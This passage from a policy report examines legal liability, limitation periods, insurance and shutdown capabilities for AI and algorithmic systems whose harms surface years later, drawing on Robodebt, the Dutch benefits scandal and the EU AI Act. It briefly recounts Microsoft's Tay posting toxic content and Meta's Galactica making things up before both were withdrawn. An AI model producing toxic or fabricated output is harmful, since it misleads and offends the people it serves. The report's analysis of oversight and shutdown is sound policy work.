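The directive's larger gap is in the kinds of harm it covers. Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of private data. They can't claim for discrimination alone or for purely financial loss. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand must pay for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. The directive would not have covered most of what happened to the Dutch parents, the students or the victims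 of Robodebt. It also wouldn't cover the leaked invoices in the clinic example, because a leak doesn't destroy or corrupt data, though data protection law may cover them.

Countries had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and several looked likely to miss the date. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December. Until a country has such a law, victims there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

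A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including some for discrimination, but would have left time limits to national law. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act is enough.

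### How long other laws allow

In England and Wales, a negligence claim normally expires six years after the damage, but for hidden damage the Latent Damage Act 1986 allows three years from when the victim could have known about it, up to 15 years after the careless act. The 15-year limit doesn't apply if the defendant deliberately concealed the facts, and personal injury claims have no final limit.

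American limits for discrimination are much shorter. A rejected job applicant must complain to a government agency within 180 days, or 300 in most states. For credit discrimination, the limit is five years from the violation. For errors in credit reports, it is two years from discovery, but no more than five from the violation.

The next table covers hypothetical cases in which a system harms someone on its first day of deployment, nobody hides anything, and the victim sues a month after discovering the cause. For injuries that appear slowly, the delay before discovery is the time the illness takes to show.

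| Claim | Limit | 2 years | 6 years | 11 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, seized money | 6 months from the seizure | No | No | No | No |
| US, job discrimination | 180 or 300 days | No | No | No | No |
| US, credit discrimination | 5 years | Yes | No | No | No |
| US, credit report errors | 2 years from discovery, at most 5 | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU directive, property or data | 3 years from awareness, at most 10 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
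| England, negligent property damage | 6 years, or 3 from knowledge, at most 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU directive, slow-appearing injury | 3 years from awareness, at most 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| England, negligent personal injury | 3 years from knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Discrimination is among the hardest harms for a victim to notice, yet it has some of the shortest time limits. Short limits make sense when an employee knows about the decision and might get the job back, but much less sense when an applicant learns from a study three years later that the hiring tool was biased. The US Congress corrected a similar problem for pay in 2009 by letting each discriminatory pay cheque start a new period for filing a claim, although this doesn't help people who never got the job.

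For systems in use for many years, it also matters whether the time limit runs from each person's harm or from the product's release. Suppose an app harms the same number of people every month and its flaw comes to light after 11 years. With a limit of five years from each person's harm, about 45% of the victims can still sue. With a ten-year long-stop from a single release date, none can. If the flaw comes to light after nine years, 56% can still sue under the first rule, and all of them can under the second if they sue within a year. For a physical product, the ten years start separately for each item sold. It is less clear whether each new customer of an online chatbot gets a fresh ten years.

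Courts have begun to apply discovery rules to AI. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train models. OpenAI argued that some claims missed the three-year limit because the newspaper should have known about the training by 2020. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss those claims because OpenAI had not shown that a careful publisher would have discovered the specific copying by then. The ruling only let the claims proceed, but it suggests that general news about AI training doesn't necessarily start the time limit. Many US states also pause the limit until a child turns 18, including in lawsuits over social media's effects on children. In California, someone injured at 12 usually has until their 20th birthday to sue.

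### What asbestos and DES changed

Courts dealt with long-delayed harms well before AI. Asbestos can cause cancer 20 to 50 years after a worker breathes it in. If the time limit for suing had started at exposure, most claims would have expired before the workers fell ill, so American courts and legislatures increasingly started it at the illness or its discovery.

The drug DES also made it hard to find the right defendant. Doctors prescribed it to pregnant women from the 1940s until 1971, when researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters. A few hundred companies had made the drug, and by then most daughters couldn't find out whose pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let them sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay damages in proportion to its market share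 unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills in question.

New York's time limit for suing over the drug DES ran from exposure. In 1986 the state legislature introduced a discovery rule and reopened expired DES claims for one year. A legislature could do the same for an AI harm, although defendants would object that they had relied on the old deadline.

Market-share liability might suit cases where many programs contain the same insecure function and nobody knows which AI model wrote each copy. But drug companies all made DES to the same formula, whereas AI models differ in how often they make a mistake. If model A wrote 60% of the code and made the mistake once per 1,000 functions, while model B wrote 40% and made it four times per 1,000, B would be responsible for about 73% of the flaws, but its developer would pay only 40% of the damages under a market-share rule. A fair division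 would need error rates for old versions of the models, measured before their developers withdrew them.

### Which insurance policy pays

A successful claim is worth little if the company can't pay, and many companies could pay large claims only through insurance. An *occurrence* policy covers harm that happens during the policy year, even if the claim comes decades later. A *claims-made* policy covers claims made during the policy year, usually only if the mistake happened after an agreed start date.

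Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects people in 2026 and they sue in 2031. The 2026 insurer pays under occurrence cover, while the 2031 insurer pays under claims-made cover if the company still has a policy. If the company closed in 2029, it may have no claims-made cover unless it bought an extension for late claims.

Asbestos claims showed that even occurrence cover can be hard to apply, because an illness that develops over 30 years has no single date. In 1981 a US appeals court decided in *Keene v. Insurance Company of North America* that every insurer whose policy was in force between the first exposure and the appearance of the disease could be liable. A dependency on a chatbot that forms slowly would be similarly hard to date, unlike a rejected job application.

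Insurers set money aside for claims *incurred but not reported*. If €4 million in claims have arrived for a given year, and the insurer estimates from experience that this is 40% of the eventual total, it expects €10 million and reserves €6 million for the rest. If the €4 million is actually 10% of the total, the total will be €40 million and the reserve will be €30 million too small. Insurers have little experience with AI on which to base that percentage.

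This uncertainty gives insurers a reason to exclude AI altogether. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a standard exclusion for generative AI is already in thousands of American general liability policies. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counted 2,369 records of such exclusions in force and found no product from a state-licensed insurer to replace the lost cover. Most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, which could leave claims in dispute, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

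The exclusions are a particular problem for late-discovered harm under claims-made cover. If the hiring company's insurer adds an AI exclusion in 2030, the 2031 claim isn't covered, even though the policy in force when the mistake was made had no exclusion. An occurrence policy from 2026 would not be affected by the later exclusion.

In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over what the new AI exclusions cover. For example, if a manager rejects an applicant after reading a chatbot's summary of their CV, the insurer and the company could disagree about whether the loss arose from AI. An exclusion limited to generative AI would probably not apply to a simple risk score.

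### When the developer no longer exists

A company can disappear long before anyone discovers the harm it caused. The Product Liability Directive lets victims sue several other companies, but not in every case. If a small firm built an app on a larger company's defective AI model, the victim can sue the model's developer as the maker of a component. If the developer no longer exists, the app maker is still liable. The importer is also liable for products from outside the EU.

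A shop or other distributor is liable only if it can't identify the manufacturer, importer or its own supplier. When a European manufacturer is known but bankrupt, the customer usually can't claim from the shop. The directive lets countries set up compensation funds for such victims, preferably without public money.

Organisations that used the system may also remain liable under other laws. An employer normally still has to answer a discrimination claim after its software supplier has closed. Public agencies are the most dependable defendants because they rarely disappear. Parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal could be paid billions because the state was responsible, and a failed start-up could not have afforded that.

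A fund works best if companies pay into it while they are still profitable. The American asbestos producer Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and a trust took over its victims' claims in 1988. Far more people filed claims than the trust's planners had expected. In 1995 the trust began paying new claimants only 10% of the assessed value of their claims, and in 2001 it cut that share to 5%.

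## Whether a shutdown capability is worth having when harm is found late

Compensation often arrives late, and sometimes the right to it has expired or the money has run out. That makes preventing harm more important, and one way to do it is to require that somebody can switch a system off. But it isn't obvious what this achieves when nobody notices the harm for a decade.

### The sceptical argument

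The case against relying on a stop function has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People discover many serious harms from automated systems only after years.
2. By then, the system has done most of the harm it will ever do.
3. Stopping the system does not undo that harm.
4. So a law that requires a stop function does little against such harms.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which proposes ways to handle dangerous AI models after release, warns that some bad outcomes take time to develop and that a model becomes harder to withdraw as more users depend on it. *Principes voor profilering* (2026), a report by the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a Dutch government advisory body, points out that people may recognise new forms of discrimination only after large groups have suffered from them. The commission's final report adds that intervening only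 afterwards is not enough, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026).

None of them draws the sceptical conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to prepare for shutdowns, and the commission wants the government to stop profiling citizens now. The full argument therefore combines premises from different sources, but it is worth testing properly because each premise describes some of the cases above quite well.

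### Warnings that nobody acted on

The first premise is weaker than it looks, because people can discover a harm years before anyone stops it. Government lawyers objected to Robodebt's method before the pilot began, and in the childcare model's first year, the Dutch deputy ombudsman asked about its citizenship indicator. Either system would have harmed far fewer people if somebody had stopped it at the first warning.

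A sceptic can reasonably reply that officials in both cases could already stop the system and chose not to. The Australian department even paused its online system in January 2017, then resumed it. A law requiring a stop function would have given these officials no new power.

Who holds the power to shut a system down seems to matter more than whether that power exists. A court or regulator has less reason than the operator to protect the system. But an outside body can also make mistakes, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman did when it cleared Robodebt based on false information.

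Hindsight also makes early warnings look more reliable than they were, since people forget the wrong ones. But a warning can justify a short pause even if it is probably wrong. Suppose a system brings €1 million of benefits a year and has six years left to run. If a warning about it is right, the system also does €5 million of harm a year. Pausing it for three months to investigate costs €250,000 if the warning is wrong. If the warning is right, stopping the system for good saves €4 million a year for six years, or €24 million. The pause is worth it on average even if only about one warning in a hundred is right, provided the investigation reaches the correct answer.

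Some harms give no usable warning. The clinic's invoice page was missing a permission check, but its code would have looked ordinary until somebody exploited the flaw. The first premise holds for harms like that.

### How much harm is still to come

The second premise depends on how the flow of harm changes over time. In the earlier example, stopping after four of the five years prevented 20% of the harm if the flow was constant and about 52% if it doubled every year. A late stop also protects people who have not yet encountered the system. If DUO had kept its risk score, new students applying for the larger grant would have been scored too, and the stop in the eleventh year prevented that.

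However, many people have probably come to rely on a system whose use keeps doubling. O'Brien and colleagues give two examples of quick shutdowns. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic posts, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for science, after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for other products to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many other products use.

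The second premise is true of systems that do nearly all their harm at launch, like the lender's one-off credit score. But lawmakers have to decide whether to require a stop function before they know which systems will cause harm, or when. The requirement can be worthwhile overall even if it is useless in many cases.

### Stopping so that repair can begin

The third premise is true, but stopping the system can make repair manageable. An agency that refunds wrongful debts while its system keeps issuing new ones will never finish. The American transplant network barred the race-based kidney formulas and began restoring waiting time about five months later. Australia promised refunds six months after it stopped raising debts solely from averaged income. This order doesn't prove that stopping was necessary for repair, since the same admission of fault may have led to both.

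A shutdown can also preserve evidence. If a system keeps learning from new data, the version that harmed people may soon be gone, and investigators can't then rerun its decisions. But O'Brien and colleagues count several measures as shutdown, including cutting the power to a model, which leaves the evidence intact, and decommissioning it, which can mean destroying the model and its data. A duty to shut a system down should therefore come with a duty to keep a copy.

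The sceptic can reply that repair often needs something other than a stop. Dropping the all-or-nothing rule would have helped the Dutch parents more than switching off the model. A stop also does little about effects that no longer depend on the system, such as AI-written code already in use or, apparently, the changed opinions in the X experiment. The third premise is therefore a serious objection in cases involving code, published text or changed opinions, but a weaker one for decisions that an agency can reopen.

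### What it costs to stop

A shutdown can do harm beyond the lost benefits considered so far. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a widely used AI model could break its customers' applications and, in some industries, lead to deaths. They therefore treat a shutdown as the last of five kinds of correction. The other four are blocking particular users, limiting how often people use the model, restricting its abilities and forbidding certain uses. If a late-discovered harm comes from one use of a general model, forbidding that use may prevent nearly as much harm as a shutdown, with much smaller drawbacks.

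They also recommend that developers and customers agree on fallback systems in advance. The fallback is often for people to do the work themselves, which assumes they still can.

A Polish study of colonoscopies has raised doubts about that. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can develop into bowel cancer, and an AI tool can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, summarises the study, which Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025. The researchers looked back at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four centres had performed without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced the tool and the rest in the three months after.

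Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these unassisted colonoscopies (226 of 795). Afterwards they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If a hospital group that performs 1,000 colonoscopies a month withdrew its AI and detection fell by the same amount, its doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients a month than before they had the tool (95% confidence interval 16 to 105).

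Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, called it the first study with real-world data that might indicate such a loss of skill. The evidence is tentative because the centres did not randomly decide which doctors would be exposed to AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could also explain the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urges caution for this reason. For example, the total number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled after the AI arrived, so doctors may have had less time for each patient.

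Once the centres had the AI, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, according to The Hospitalist, so doctors couldn't save it for difficult patients or for easy ones. Even the examinations with AI found adenomas in only about 25% of cases, below the rate before the AI was introduced. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI made up for, or something else had lowered detection for everyone.

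The researchers were surprised that detection fell more at centres where it had started higher, and concluded that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three.

The review found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill, so this is an early signal rather than an established effect. It is also uncertain how much the AI helps patients. Randomised trials suggested that it improves detection, but *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that more recent studies of everyday practice have questioned this.

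If doctors do lose skill by relying on the AI, a late shutdown becomes more disruptive. But they would lose that skill whether or not the law required a shutdown function. Hospitals can limit the loss by having doctors regularly work without the AI, which would also keep a later shutdown manageable.

### What the power to stop is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if left alone. Development is irreversible, while waiting keeps both choices open. They showed that if better information may arrive later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even to someone who doesn't mind risk. This value of being able to change course is now called *option value* (or, more precisely, quasi-option value).

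A shutdown capability keeps a choice open in the same way. Take the system from the earlier example, with benefits of €1 million a year, and suppose that it would run for ten years and has a 25% chance of causing €5 million of harm a year. If nobody can stop it, launching it loses €2.5 million on average. If the operator can stop it once the harm is discovered, each remaining year without the harmful system saves €4 million. With discovery after T years, the average value of the power to stop is:

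0.25 × €4 million × (10 − T)

The table also shows the value if half of the earlier harm can be repaired, but only once the system is off.

| Harm discovered after | Value if earlier harm is permanent | Value if half can be repaired after a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | €9.0 million | €9.6 million |
| 4 years | €6.0 million | €8.5 million |
| 7 years | €3.0 million | €7.4 million |
| 9 years | €1.0 million | €6.6 million |

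The power to stop is worth more the sooner people learn about the harm and the more of it they can still reverse. If stopping is a condition of repair, the power keeps much of its value even after nine years. (The last column is an upper limit, because it ignores what the repair costs and credits all of it to the stop.)

The example also supports part of the sceptical argument. If earlier harm is permanent, the ability to stop the system makes the launch worthwhile on average only if people would discover the harm within seven and a half years. An operator who expects harm to take nine years to appear shouldn't launch the system on the grounds that it has an off switch. But once the system is running, the ability to stop it is still worth €1 million on average in the ninth year, probably far more than it costs to build a stop function into most software.

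As with the pesticide model, weighing harm against benefits in this way makes no sense for unlawful discrimination.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, resembles the sceptical argument.

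Collingridge instead recommended choosing technologies that remain easy to correct and watching for signs of error, because people are bad at foreseeing harm. By that standard, a stop button is only a small part of a shutdown capability. For example, a hospital that can legally switch off its AI has little freedom to do so if none of its staff can work without it.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains several duties to stop or withdraw high-risk systems. The table compares them with SB 1047, a California bill that never became law.

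| Rule | Who has to act | When | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Before the system goes on sale or into use | Let the person overseeing it interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Provider | On having reason to think the system breaks the Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisation using the system | On having reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights | Suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities |
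| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developer of a very large model | Before training begins | Be able to shut down the model promptly |

Article 14 comes closest to requiring a stop function, but the sceptical argument against it is strong. A stop button helps only when the person overseeing the system can see that it is doing harm, and the Dutch caseworkers did not even see the risk scores.

Article 20 is better suited to late discovery because it can apply years after the sale. *Withdrawal* keeps a system from reaching new customers, while *recall* means taking back or disabling copies already in use. The article's usefulness depends on how well the provider looks for problems, and Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after the sale. Even a successful recall affects only the software, and none of the articles in the table requires anyone to reopen past decisions or compensate the people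 they affected.

These duties will apply no earlier than December 2027, and only to high-risk systems. According to the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, the foundation Algorithm Audit found in a 2025 study that the Dutch government had rated just 13 of its 370 algorithms as high-risk, and criticised those ratings. An agency that wrongly rates its system as low-risk might not prepare for any of these duties.

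California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. The bill addressed catastrophes, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage, so it would have done little about slow harms. It would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and its shutdown requirement would have covered only copies of the model under the developer's control. O'Brien and colleagues similarly note that restrictions on models anyone can download are largely unenforceable.

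### Staged release and approvals that expire

A regulator can limit how many people a system affects before anyone knows whether it is safe, instead of relying on a late shutdown. In a *staged release*, the operator starts with a small group and expands if no harm appears. Suppose a million people want to use a system and its harm takes three years to become visible. A full launch exposes all of them for three years, while a first stage of 5% exposes 50,000. But the other 950,000 wait three years for any benefit, and companies will press for shorter stages, which would miss this harm.

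A staged release can also make harm easier to detect. If the operator chooses the first users at random, the people still waiting form a comparison group. Economists made a rough comparison of this kind using Facebook's gradual arrival at American colleges.

An expiring approval addresses a different problem, warnings that nobody acts on. Normally a system keeps running until somebody decides to stop it. With an expiring approval, it stops when the approval expires unless somebody shows that it should continue.

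An expiry date on DUO's risk score would have helped only if the reviews had measured who was being checked. With a three-year approval from 2012, the score would have come up for review in 2015, 2018 and 2021. If each review had an even chance of finding the bias, such a system would run for six years on average, compared with the eleven years DUO's score ran. But a 2019 review and a 2021 government inventory both looked for direct discrimination, found none and left the score in use.

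Reviews can also become a formality. The European Union's pesticide approvals expire, but it often extends them when the review is late, as it did for the weedkiller glyphosate in 2022. Under the AI Act, certificates from independent inspectors expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. However, providers of systems for hiring, credit or public benefits generally assess their own compliance, so they have no certificate to expire.

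### The call to end profiling in the Netherlands

A government can also stop using a whole type of system without waiting to discover harm in each one. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, which the Dutch government set up in 2022 partly because of the childcare benefits scandal, recommended this in May 2026. It said public bodies should end their current and planned uses of data-driven profiling, which selects people based on patterns in data about groups, and instead check people at random or check everyone.

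If the government still considers a profile necessary, the commission wants it to first prove that the profile is necessary, proportionate and free of discriminatory effects. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) calls this a temporary halt, but the commission sets no end date.

The commission wants a central supervisor to assess profiles before agencies use them, partly because several agencies may repeatedly select the same people. Suppose five agencies each check 1% of the population a year but 4% of one neighbourhood. Each agency may consider a gap of three percentage points acceptable. But if the selections are independent, someone in that neighbourhood has an 18% chance of at least one check a year, compared with 5% elsewhere, and no single agency would see this larger gap.

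The commission also argues that agencies have rarely shown that profiling works. Commission member Sennay Ghebreab goes further in an interview with the University of Amsterdam, saying research supports the view that random sampling is at least as effective. This is hard to reconcile with DUO's figures, in which targeted checks found misuse about ten times as often as random ones. The commission makes a better argument in its report, that checks are meant to make people follow the rules, not to catch as many offenders as possible. People who don't fit the profile may cheat more if they expect nobody to check them. But the commission presents this as a theoretical possibility, and DUO's figures can't show whether it happened.

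The sceptic's first premise doesn't apply to ending profiling, because nobody has to discover a harm before the stop. But agencies would also lose profiles that do no harm, and the commission acknowledges that the change would be drastic for them. Random checks would have spread the ruinous debts more evenly, but they wouldn't have protected the Dutch parents from the all-or-nothing rule.

The government has not adopted the advice. Sandra Beckerman, a Socialist MP, proposed a motion to carry it out. Interior Minister Pieter Heerma took the commission's warnings seriously but called the motion premature, according to the debate record in Tweede Kamer's *Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten*. Parliament rejected the motion on 16 June, with six parties in favour, according to Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten* (2026). In a letter of 2 July, Ministerie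 van BZK's *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme juni 2026* (2026), Heerma promised to respond to the advice together with the commission's final report, but could not yet say when.

Amnesty International wants a legal ban on risk profiling by public bodies. It also wants them to stop now instead of waiting for the ban (Van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026). Meanwhile, DUO is developing a new system to select students for checks. Delta's *Commission* reports that the education minister, Rianne Letschert, has confirmed that the system will be independently audited before DUO uses it. Most of the earlier disparity arose when employees chose whom to visit, so the audit will need to cover their choices as well as the algorithm.
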